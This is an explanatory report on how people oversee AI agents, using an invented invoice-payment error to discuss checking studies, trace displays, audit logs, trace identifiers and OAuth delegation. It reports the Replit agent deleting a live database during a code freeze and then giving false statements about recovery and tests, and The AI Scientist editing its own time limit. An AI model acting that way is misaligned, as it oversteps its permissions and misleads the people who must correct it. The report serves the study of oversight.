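Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how such habits change as people gain experience. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping, and half of all turns last no more than about 45 seconds.

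Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each action and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, took a less favourable view, emphasising that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often.

The increase in interruptions is weaker evidence of careful watching than it first seems, because people who switch off approval prompts have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad action that they could otherwise have refused at the prompt. Suppose that people at every level of experience interrupted 1% of turns under manual approval and 21% under automatic approval. If the share of turns under automatic approval matches the share of sessions, an increase in that share from 20% to 40% would raise the overall interruption rate from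 5% to 9%, even if nobody became better at watching. The true gap is probably smaller, but it would still account for part of the increase.

Interruptions also remain rare compared with the amount of work. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, each user prompt sets off an average of about ten actions. An experienced user who interrupts 9% of turns would therefore do so about once every 110 actions. Many interruptions don't involve an error. In the February data, users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or corrections (32%). They also interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they already had enough help to continue alone (7%).

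The later report gives better evidence for the strategy reading. People made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry them out, so most of them were still setting the direction. Users with more expertise in the task also let the agent do more per prompt, about 12 actions compared with five for novices. Their sessions ended in verified success more often, 28–33% of the time for people with at least intermediate expertise compared with 15% for novices. Users can therefore give the agent more freedom without giving up control.

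But expertise in a task isn't the same as experience with an agent, and only expertise was associated with fixing more silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Anthropic's measure of success can also miss silent defects. It counted a session as a verified success if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation, but a program with a silent defect can still pass tests and satisfy the user. The February figures may also partly reflect who keeps using the product. They cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day.

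Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish between how careful people think they are, what they do to check, and whether they actually fix the defect. Interruptions are a form of checking, so they can't show whether experienced users catch more errors. Both readings may be right, for different kinds of error. Someone who lets the agent run and steps in when it gets stuck or heads the wrong way loses little by not approving each step. The same habit offers hardly any protection from an error like the Oskell payment, because the agent doesn't slow down, repeat itself or do anything else that would prompt an experienced user to pause it.

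## Checking the finished work

Nothing about the Oskell payment gives someone watching the run a reason to pause it, so the bookkeeper will most likely have to find the payment afterwards. The agent has stopped by then, so the bookkeeper can compare records without having to keep up with it. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues more about this kind of review than about any other form of oversight. But extra time only helps people who know what to look for, and people miss some errors even after quite a lot of checking.

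### The four steps of a check

To correct an error, a person has to think of what could be wrong, obtain evidence that would show it, interpret that evidence correctly, and fix the result. Dissanayake and colleagues followed programmers through similar steps in 71 tasks where a coding agent had left a silent defect. They used each participant's messages, test runs and edits to work out how far the participant had got in checking the work.

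| Step | What it takes in the Oskell case | Tasks that got this far, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Think of what could be wrong | Suspect that a payment went to a firm with a similar name | 40 |
| Obtain evidence that would show it | Open the invoice and the bank's record of the payment | 35 |
| Read the evidence correctly | Notice that one name ends in "Services" and the other in "Supplies" | 30 |
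| Correct the result | Recover the money, pay the right firm and repair the accounts | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, so they fixed 28 of the 71, or 39%.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did some checking beyond the automatic checks that the program had to pass. But in 23 tasks, this extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code without saying what to look for. For 29 of the 43 defects that remained, people never did a check aimed at a particular requirement of the task. The other 14 remained because people failed at one of the later steps.

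In one task, the agent had to write a program that totals each member's charges, allowing for refunds and cancellations. The defective version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this. Testing a cancelled charge would address a real risk but miss the defect, because the program handles cancellations correctly. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the program would return the full charge instead of zero.

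Nine of the 12 people who had this task fixed the defect. Only one of 12 fixed a scheduling program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. That defect shows up only if someone tests a class that starts the same minute another ends. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

A checker's detection rate is roughly the product of their success rates at the first three steps, and the fourth determines how many of the detected errors they fix. In this experiment, the success rate was 56% at the first step and about 87% at each of the others. If participants had been perfect at the last three steps, they would have fixed 40 defects this way instead of 26. If they had instead made a relevant check in every task, with no improvement at the later steps, they would have fixed about 46. That figure is probably too high, since the defects people didn't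 think to look for may also have been harder to recognise and fix. Still, the comparison suggests that telling a bookkeeper what to look for will achieve more than telling them to look more carefully.

Feedback seems to have helped participants choose more relevant checks. After they saw the results of their first three tasks, they were no more likely to do extra checking than before, but the share of tasks with a relevant check rose from 50% to 63%, and the share in which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Only the improvements in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant.

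The first step may also explain why advanced programmers fixed far more silent defects than beginners, while frequent users of agents did no better than occasional ones. People can learn how refunds go wrong by writing billing programs, but they may learn much less by asking an agent to write them.

### Failing with the evidence in hand

In five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, studied a similar difficulty in 86 Python programmers. The programmers judged assertions, lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result. Language models had written the assertions, and half were wrong.

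The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what they would have achieved by guessing. They were equally confident about both. In one of the paper's examples, a program should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some limit. The assertion compares the numbers in pairs but skips every pair of equal numbers, so if 5 appears twice, it ignores the two closest numbers. The line looks sensible because a program shouldn't compare a number with itself. To spot the error, a reader has to notice that the line excludes equal values instead of equal positions.

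Plain-language explanations gave no overall benefit. People judged assertions less accurately with poor explanations than with good ones, and they were more confident with poor explanations than with none.

With judgments like these, a person's approval adds little. Suppose that one assertion in 40 is wrong. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the wrong ones, so the share of accepted assertions that are wrong would be

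(0.025 × 0.51) ÷ (0.025 × 0.51 + 0.975 × 0.74) ≈ 0.017

or about one in 58. A bookkeeper comparing two company names should do far better. But these results are a problem for the idea that people can review an agent's tests instead of its work. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that nobody would need to read the code at all if people could guarantee the tests. Someone would still have to judge whether the tests were right.

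Correcting the result can fail too. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, gave eight people a failed run by a team of AI agents and a list of what had gone wrong. The participants had half an hour to get the right answer from the agents by editing earlier messages and restarting the run from there. All of them made edits, but only two got the exact answer. Newer agents may be easier to steer, and anyone who just wanted the answer could have looked it up, but the result shows that knowing what went wrong may not be enough to get an agent to do the task properly.

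An agent's correction also needs checking. Developers complained to Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review all the code again after each fix, because the agent might have changed other parts. If the bookkeeper tells the agent to "fix the Oskell payment", it might pay Oskell Print Services and stop there. Someone would still have to ask Oskell Print Supplies to return the $1,840 and reopen the order the agent had wrongly marked as paid.

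People get little warning that a check has failed. In the first round of the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants' average confidence was 4.1 out of 5 when they missed the defect and 4.3 when they fixed it.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were more informative, averaging 4.1 for defects they caught and 3.5 for those they missed. Sixteen people caught one defect and missed another, and on average they rated themselves almost a full point higher on the one they caught. These ratings are a poor way to compare people, because each person uses the scale differently. But a bookkeeper who feels that they checked less thoroughly than usual this month may well be right.

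Successful checks also took nearly twice as long as failed ones, and participants spent more of that time not typing (62%, compared with 43% when they missed the defect). They may have been reading or thinking during these pauses, but the recordings can't confirm it. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish successful checks from failed ones. A visible failure seemed to improve checking only until the next correct task, after which people were more likely to return to generic checks or misread what they found.

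### Pizza, recipes and an aquarium

The programmers could rerun the code whenever they wanted, but someone returning to a computer-use agent has to start from its final answer and its trace. The trace is the account of steps, reasons and screenshots that the interface displays. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, report three studies of how well people can check an agent's work from its trace. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm with some experience of agents.

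In the first study, participants used the Magentic-UI agent to do three tasks at the same time: put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, list all the appetizers with tuna on a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times in a year. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations. Some participants missed the errors, while others noticed one but accepted it or didn't manage to correct it.

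The participant who got the wrong pizza order had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log recorded that the agent had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. The participant needed to check the cart to see what would arrive, because the log showed only what the agent had supposedly done.

In most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent had not scrolled down to the site's appetizer section, although its heading was visible. A missing recipe is hard to notice because every recipe on the list can still be correct. The bookkeeper has the same problem if the agent overlooks an invoice in the mailbox. Every payment will match its invoice. The agent will report 39 payments in the chat instead of 40, but only someone who knows how many invoices there were can notice the error.

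The aquarium task went wrong in more ways. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price, and only two people realised this. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

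Some results were hard to classify as right or wrong. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed each wanted to handle this differently. One person saw that one of the six recipes was missing from the list and considered five good enough. A bookkeeper can't accept a missing invoice in the same way, but most people have some tasks where "good enough" is a sensible standard, and the agent can't always know which ones.

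### Showing the process or the requirements

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so in the second study the researchers tried three shorter displays. Participants reviewed finished runs and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also say they had too little information, which counted as the right response for some tasks. They could open the full trace with any display.

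| Display | What it shows | Accuracy when the agent's answer was wrong | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | The answer and a short justification, with links to screenshots | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | What the answer must satisfy, and what the agent assumed | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

The flowchart, which put the most emphasis on the agent's process, had the worst results. When people accepted a wrong answer, their most common justification was that the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

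A bad process often leads to a bad answer, and several participants found errors by noticing a missing step. But evidence can only help a reviewer tell a right answer from a wrong one if it would look different in the two cases. A flowchart of the invoice run would show "find invoice, find supplier, match to open order, pay" for all 40 payments. It would look as reasonable for Oskell as for the other 39, because the agent followed a sensible sequence of steps and made a bad choice within one of them. A summary that leaves out the choices within each step to save the reader time can leave out the error too.

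Supporting evidence can mislead people in a similar way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed all the information they would have used themselves. Another pointed out that people who follow the agent's citations retrace the agent's own steps. If the agent cites the supplier record for Oskell Print Supplies to justify the payment, the bookkeeper will find that the bank details are correct for Oskell, even though Oskell is the wrong firm to pay.

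The specification display starts from the task instead. Its requirements are what must be true for the answer to be right, and many can be written down before the agent starts. Its assumptions are choices the agent made along the way, such as treating the family as visitors from another state. For the invoice run, a requirement might be "each payment goes to the firm that sent the invoice", and an assumption might be "'Oskell Print' means Oskell Print Supplies". The bookkeeper then doesn't have to think of this possible error unprompted, which is where the programmers failed most often.

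Participants praised the assumptions for showing that the agent could have chosen differently. One also valued the specification for showing what the agent had been unable to find, whereas the other displays made the agent look confident. But participants took longer with the specification, and some felt disconnected from what the agent had done. Participants opened the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

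The comparison is only a rough guide. The percentages correspond to about 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23, so the gap between the best and worst displays is six judgments. Each display also had its own tasks, and the flowchart's may have been harder. Eight of the 12 participants had also been in the first study.

### Faster, surer and no better at finding errors

The third study was a fairer test. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original trace and four with a new interface, which linked a list of requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the trace. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the tasks across the two interfaces and encouraged participants to spend no more than five minutes on each task.

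People who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, down from 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which is only two more correct judgments out of 48. The researchers' averages for each kind of judgment imply that both came from accepting right answers that people had rejected with the old interface. Participants seem to have caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface.

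The average confidence of people who missed an error rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks next to the requirements contributed. The researchers had prepared the lists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a check mark. In the invoice run, "each payment goes to the firm that sent the invoice" would have a green check mark, and a bookkeeper in a hurry might take this as proof that someone had compared the names.

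The study had only twelve participants, so its results are compatible with anything from a moderate loss of accuracy to a large gain, and the saving in time might be due to chance. The largest effect was the rise in confidence among people who missed errors, but the interval around it only just excludes zero. A real product would also have to generate the lists automatically, which could introduce new mistakes.

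The setting may have hidden a benefit, because participants could use a web browser and many redid the task themselves, which would make the difference between the two interfaces matter less. Several said they wouldn't make this much effort in everyday life. Someone who only skims might gain more from a list of assumptions than someone who redoes the whole task, or might rely even more on the check marks.

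The studies better support a narrower conclusion, which is that listing the requirements can tell people where to look, but they still have to check something other than the agent's claim that it met them. In the third study, people who had experience with agents, knew their job was to judge the answers, and had several minutes for each one still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

### The right number from the wrong method

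Sometimes the result is fine but the process is at fault. Passi and Singh describe a test in the computational biology laboratory they studied, in which an agent had to use data from videos of fruit flies to compare how fast the flies moved with a small light on and off. The accepted method is to average the speeds for each fly and then average across the flies.

The agent's figures fell within the range the scientists had set for a correct answer, so it would have passed if they had checked only its output. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong" after they reviewed the agent's work and found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average.

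Suppose, for example, that five flies have average speeds of 6, 9, 10, 11 and 14 millimetres per second. The group average is 10, and an agent that uses only the third fly will also report 10. If it uses only the fifth fly next time, it will report 14, which is 40% too high. Even the first answer doesn't show how much the flies differ, which a scientist needs to know before claiming anything about flies in general.

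A plausible result can also be slightly wrong. In another task at the laboratory, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher first checked the labels by plotting the left and right front legs, which should move alternately when a fly walks. This plot would expose a serious mistake, but it would still look right if every label were off by one frame. That can happen when an agent moves data between programming languages, because some count video frames from zero and others from one. To find the error, the researcher would have to compare some labels with the exact frames.

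### When to check the result and when to check the process

A reviewer can check the result by comparing it with what it should be, regardless of how the agent got there, or check the process by asking whether the agent used an acceptable method and carried it out correctly. One check can take much more work than the other.

In one task used by Epperson and colleagues, a team of five agents had to find the two US cities, among those where presidents were born, that are farthest apart from west to east. The correct answer is Braintree and Honolulu. The agents exchanged 90 messages and got it wrong. Their log runs to 7,230 words, which takes half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Someone with a list of presidents' birthplaces and a map could check the answer in much less time without opening the log.

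They would need it to find out why the agents failed. In one part of the study, six people looked for the causes of such failures. These participants knew the right answer and had 15 minutes for each run. They spent about ten of those minutes reading before they tried changing anything.

Checking the result is enough when a person can describe a correct result, can see the whole result, and doesn't care how the agent produced it. Most of the invoice run meets these conditions. A payment is correct if it was made only once, for the amount owed, to the right account of the firm that sent the invoice. The bookkeeper can check all of this against the invoice and any earlier payments. It doesn't matter whether the agent searched for the supplier by name or number.

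The process matters more when the result doesn't show what is missing. Comparing payments with invoices works only for the invoices the agent found. To learn whether it found them all, the bookkeeper has to look at where and how it searched, or search the mailbox independently. One participant in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues said they could check particular facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete.

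Checking how the work was done also matters when the method is part of what people want. Passi and Singh mention The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments ran over a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A person who looked only at the experimental results might not notice. Similarly, if an agent can't find a purchase order for a genuine invoice and creates one, the right supplier gets the right amount, but the company loses the protection that purchase orders are supposed to provide.

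A process check alone is enough only if the method is known to work, the inputs are right, and there is good evidence that the agent followed the method. If a spreadsheet formula adds up the 40 payments, a bookkeeper can check the formula and the cells it covers without adding up the numbers again. An agent, however, may depart from its plan, so a person who reads only the plan has checked neither the process the agent followed nor the result.

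Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues relied on agents when they couldn't judge the work themselves. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding they "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. This is better than asking one agent twice, but two agents that both search for "Oskell Print" could easily choose the same wrong supplier.

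The two kinds of check would find different problems in the invoice run. Comparing all 40 invoices with the bank's records would reveal the wrong payee, but the other 39 comparisons wouldn't show that the agent's method was unsafe. Those payments were correct because no other supplier had a similar name, much as the fly data was correct because the agent happened to pick a typical fly. Checking how the agent identifies suppliers would reveal the weakness before it caused another error, but wouldn't show whether the agent had mistyped an amount.

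After finding the Oskell payment, the bookkeeper therefore needs to find out how the agent chose the supplier. If it always takes the closest match by name, it made the 200 payments of the previous five months the same way. It could have made the same mistake with any other suppliers that have similar names, even if no unpaid firm has called yet.

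## Recording what the agent did across several systems

The bank can show the bookkeeper every payment from the past five months, but not how the agent chose each supplier. The agent chose by searching the accounting system, which may not have logged the searches because they changed nothing in it. Unless other software kept the searches and their results, the bookkeeper can only check the 200 earlier payments one by one.

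An audit trail is supposed to prevent this. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes one as a chronological record that reveals tampering and links technical events to decisions such as approvals. The paper is mainly about building and releasing language models, and it reports that the information needed for a trail is scattered across tracking tools, configuration files and email threads. Office agents have the same problem. If the purchasing manager's hold on a payment were recorded in the same trail as the payment, a reviewer could see that the agent had either ignored it or never received it.

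### What a reviewer needs to know

A reviewer who looks into the Oskell payment has seven questions, and no single system can answer them all.

| Question | Answer for the Oskell payment | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the person ask for? | Pay this month's supplier invoices | The software that runs the agent |
| What did the agent do? | Matched the invoice to supplier 2217 and paid $1,840 | The same software |
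| In which systems? | Mailbox, accounting system, bank and chat | Each system, for its own part |
| On whose authority? | The bookkeeper's | The original request, since the bank has only a login |
| On what information? | The invoice, and a search that returned two suppliers | Possibly nowhere |
| With what effect? | Oskell Print Supplies has the money, and its order is marked as paid | The bank and the accounting system |
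| Can anyone undo it? | The ledger entry, yes. The payment, only if the firm returns the money | The rules of each system |

The information behind a decision is the easiest part of the record to lose, because the agent can finish its work without anyone storing what it read. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) argues that records should link the request, the retrieved data, the tool calls, the human approval and the final action in one recoverable chain.

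### Three accounts of the same run

The agent's account consists of the messages it writes, including its summary and any reasons it gives. The software that runs the agent produces the runtime log. This software passes each tool call to another program and receives the result. The mailbox, the accounting system, the bank and the chat service each keep their own logs.

An agent's own account of what it did is the easiest record to read but the least reliable. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, sorts the links between recorded events by their source. The runtime can record some links directly, such as which tool returned which result. People or models infer others afterwards. The agent itself reports the rest, and these links are the weakest because an agent can cite a passage it didn't use or act on something it never mentions.

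Suppose the agent explains that it chose Oskell Print Supplies because that firm had an open order. The runtime log can show whether the agent looked at the order before choosing, but not whether the order was the reason. To test that, someone would have to repeat the choice without the open order, probably several times, and see whether the agent chose differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers log how retrieved information influenced an agent's decisions, but they can log only that the agent retrieved the information and have to infer its influence.

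The runtime log doesn't depend on the agent's honesty or memory, but it covers only what passes through the runtime. If the bookkeeper briefly takes over the browser, those clicks may be missing. A computer-use agent's log can also be hard to interpret, because an entry like "Click at 640, 412" means little without a screenshot. And the log may show only that the agent clicked "submit" and a new page loaded, which doesn't prove that the bank made the payment.

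The bank's log is much better evidence that the money moved, but it doesn't show the invoice or the search. The accounting system's log can also mislead, because its entry "paid" may mean only that a person or an agent marked the invoice as paid.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no changes without permission. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. After the deletion, the agent gave a confident but wrong answer about whether it could be undone.

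The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Replit's introductory documentation already listed database changes among the things a rollback would reverse.

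Analytics India Magazine reported that the deletion could not be reversed and that "the AI's own logs" confirmed this. Those "logs" seem to have been the agent's statements in screenshots that Lemkin had posted. A list of the saved versions on Replit's servers would have been a useful log, and it would have suggested that the deletion could be reversed.

Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or didn't know about the recovery options. A runtime log could help show which was true by recording whether the agent had looked for saved versions before it answered. Lemkin also complained that the agent had created fake data and reports and had misrepresented the results of a software test. He later told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement instead of relying on it.

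The case also shows why a record of authority should say whether software blocked changes or someone only asked the agent not to make any. Lemkin had declared a "code freeze" but concluded that Replit had no way to enforce one, and a reviewer who read only "freeze active" in a log would not know that. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, afterwards announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollbacks and a planning-only mode for the agent. Most of the public story comes from Lemkin's own posts, so exactly what the agent did remains uncertain, but the successful rollback shows that the agent's statement was wrong.

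### The Oskell payment in six events

The company could keep a record of the invoice run like the one below, which covers only the Oskell invoice and uses invented identifiers. Every event also includes the run number, R-06, and the actor, "invoice agent, version 3, for the bookkeeper".

| Event | Follows from | System | Action and input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Agent runtime | Receive the request to pay the month's invoices | Run starts |
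| 2 | 1 | Mailbox | Open invoice 0388 | Sender: Oskell Print Services. Amount: $1,840 |
| 3 | 2 | Accounting | Search for "Oskell Print" | 2216 Oskell Print Services, 2217 Oskell Print Supplies |
| 4 | 3 | Accounting | Match invoice 0388 to supplier 2217 and mark it as paid | Order 771 closed |
| 5 | 4 | Bank | Pay $1,840 to the account of supplier 2217, for invoice 0388 | Payment P-5521 to Oskell Print Supplies |
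| 6 | 5 | Chat | Post a summary | "40 invoices paid" |

The error is now visible to anyone who compares event 2 with event 5. A person doesn't have to do this by reading, which is just as well, given how many errors people miss in long traces. If the company stores the invoices and payments from these events as two lists, a short database query can compare them:

```
SELECT i.invoice, i.sender, p.payee, p.amount
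FROM invoices i
JOIN payments p ON p.run = i.run AND p.invoice = i.invoice
WHERE p.payee <> i.sender
```

The query pairs each invoice with the payment that has the same run and invoice numbers, then lists the pairs in which the names differ. For this run it returns one line: invoice 0388, Oskell Print Services, Oskell Print Supplies, $1,840. In practice it would also return suppliers that use one name on their invoices and another at the bank. If there are six of those, the bookkeeper has seven invoices to check instead of 40.

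The query works only if the sender's name comes from the invoice and the payee's name from the bank. If the agent fills in both fields itself, it may write "Oskell Print Supplies" twice, and the query will find nothing. The query also misses any payment that has no invoice number, so the company would need to list those separately.

Another query lists every supplier search from the earlier months that returned more than one result. If nine of the 200 searches did, the bookkeeper can check those nine payments first.

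The value of each field is clearest when it is missing:

| Missing field | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Run number | The agent's payments mix with those a clerk made the same morning, and nobody can tell a restarted run from the original |
| Invoice number | The query can't pair invoices with payments. Pairing by amount fails when two invoices are for the same sum |
| Search results | The wrong payee is still visible, but not that the right supplier was in the list. The bookkeeper might conclude that the accounting system had no record of it |
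| "Follows from" | If the agent handles several invoices at once, a reviewer can't tell which search led to which payment |
| Actor | The payment looks like one the bookkeeper made by hand |
| Agent version | The bookkeeper can't tell which earlier runs used the same software |
| Bank's payment number | The record shows that the agent asked for a payment, but not which entry at the bank resulted from it |

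The sender and payee names are the only fields that show the error by themselves. The other fields help to find those names, explain the error or repair it.

### Linking events across systems

Companies that run large websites already follow single requests through dozens of programs by passing an identifier along with each request. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, defined a common format for this in W3C's *Trace Context* (2019), and later made it a formal recommendation. Dapr's *W3C trace context overview* gives this example:

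```
00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
```

The first two digits are the version of the format. The long string after them identifies the whole run, and it has so many possible values that randomly chosen ones will almost never repeat. The shorter string that follows identifies the step that sent the request, and the last two digits carry settings. Each participating program keeps the long string, replaces the shorter one with an identifier for its own step, and sends the result with its next request. A reviewer can then collect everything with the same long string and use the shorter ones to rebuild the "follows from" column.

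This works only if every program along the way keeps the identifier. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, warns that a trace breaks wherever software drops the identifier. In the invoice run, the trace would probably break at the bank. An agent that uses the bank's portal through a browser looks like any other customer, and the bank has little reason to store a customer's identifiers or show them in a statement. The Singapore Consensus says that whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents should keep trails coherent across organisations. For the invoice run, that is the company or its agent supplier, and neither controls the bank's logs.

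But they can use an older kind of identifier. If the agent enters "0388 R-06" in the payment's reference field, the bank statement will show both numbers. The runtime can also store the payment number that the bank displays. Each record then points to the other, even though the bank doesn't use Trace Context.

The systems also need to record the same kinds of information about each step. OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises such records for software in general, has drawn up conventions for AI agents. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for an agent's name, identifier and version, and for the conversation a step belongs to. The conventions are still marked "Development", so they may change.

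The defaults in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* would be little help with the Oskell payment. For each tool call, the document recommends recording the tool's name and an identifier for the call, but the input and result are optional and left out by default. The log would show that the agent ran a supplier search and that no technical error occurred, but it would not include "Oskell Print" or either of the two suppliers. A company that keeps these defaults could have a log covering all 40 invoices and still be unable to explain any of the payments.

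### Tracing a result to its inputs

Provenance is a record of where something came from and what went into it. PROV, W3C's general model for provenance, has three basic parts: entities (such as an invoice), activities (such as a search) and agents (including both people and software). Links between them show, for example, that an activity used one entity and produced another.

Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extend the model to AI agents by adding prompts, model responses and tool calls. Someone investigating the Oskell payment could follow the links backwards:

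1. The payment used the bank details of supplier 2217.
2. Those details came from the agent's choice of supplier.
3. The choice used invoice 0388 and a search result with two suppliers.

The links forward from the same choice lead to the closed order, the entry marked as paid, the payment and the chat summary. The bookkeeper has to repair all four, including the order, which someone told to "fix the Oskell payment" might overlook.

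Souza and colleagues tried their system on a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. A language model helps choose the printer's settings for each layer, partly based on its earlier choices, so one bad decision can affect the layers that follow. Their system can trace a bad result back to the prompt and data behind it. They call the evaluation preliminary, and although it shows that this tracing is possible, it doesn't show that people who use it find errors sooner.

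Provenance also doesn't show whether a decision was good or bad. Wang and colleagues stress that information can influence a decision without justifying it. The links for the Oskell payment look the same as those for the other 39, so a person or program still has to compare the names.

### Showing who acted for whom

South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, reports that systems often log an agent's actions so that they are indistinguishable from the user's. If the agent used the bookkeeper's login to pay Oskell Print Supplies and the bookkeeper later denies making the payment, the bank's log will seem to show that the bookkeeper made it.

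A partial solution already exists in OAuth, a widely used standard that lets one program use a person's account in another without having the password. The program presents a token, a kind of digital pass. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, distinguish two ways of acting for someone. In impersonation, the token identifies only the user, and the receiving system treats the agent as if it were that person. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token names both:

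```
{
  "sub": "bookkeeper@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent@company.example" }
}
```

Here "sub" is the person whose authority the token carries and "act" is the actor using it. A system that receives this token can log "invoice agent, for the bookkeeper". If the invoice agent passes part of the work to a second agent, the new token can nest one "act" inside another, with the current actor in the outer one and the previous actor in the inner one.

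Adoption is the harder part. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that developers who apply ordinary OAuth to agents without adapting it end up with impersonation or with keys that grant far too much access. Even the format for delegation isn't settled. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft standard from April, observes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent the actor. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a draft from June, adds that there are no common rules for preserving and checking a chain of actors as it passes between systems. Companies such as Microsoft and Okta have developed identity systems for agents, but South found that these systems worked together only to a limited extent.

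None of this helps much with a computer-use agent that types a password into the bank's portal. South warns that such agents bypass the controls built for programs that connect directly. If the bank lets the company create several users, the company can more simply give the agent its own login and payment limit. The bank's log will then separate the agent's payments from the bookkeeper's without any new standard.

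A separate identity shows who acted, but not whether the agent had permission for this payment. Permission to pay suppliers covers both Oskells, so a reviewer also needs the original request, the limits in force at the time and any approval. TinyFish points out in a commentary that the OpenTelemetry conventions identify the agent but not the person who authorised it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) comes closer by proposing that when one agent asks another to do something, the log should include both agents' identities and the permissions used. But its outcome field allows only "completed", "failed" or "rejected", so the log would record the Oskell payment as "completed".

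### Which event came first

Marking the invoice as paid before the bank makes the payment is unsafe if the run can stop partway, so the order of the agent's actions matters. The timestamps may show the wrong order. Suppose the accounting system recorded its entry at 10:14:50 and the bank, whose clock was 30 seconds slow, recorded the payment at 10:14:35. The payment appears to have come first, but it really took place at 10:15:05, after the agent had marked the invoice as paid.

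A reviewer can use cause and effect to work out the order of actions without comparing the systems' clocks. If the runtime received the accounting system's confirmation before it sent the request to the bank, the accounting entry came first, whatever the clocks show. The runtime therefore only has to number its requests and the replies in order. When two agents work in parallel and neither waits for the other, there may be no way to establish the order of their actions, and the record shouldn't show one.

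Wang and colleagues point out that even when events are recorded in the correct order, the order doesn't show that one led to another. If the purchasing manager posted "hold this payment" in the chat a minute before the agent paid, the agent may never have read it. Only a record of the agent opening the message would show that it had the information.

### Detecting changes to the record

A record is weak evidence if someone could have edited it after the error came to light. A common protection is a hash chain:

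h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ e(i))

Here e(i) is the text of event i, ‖ joins two items together, and H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. Each event's code, h(i), depends on the event and the code before it, so a change to any event changes every later code.

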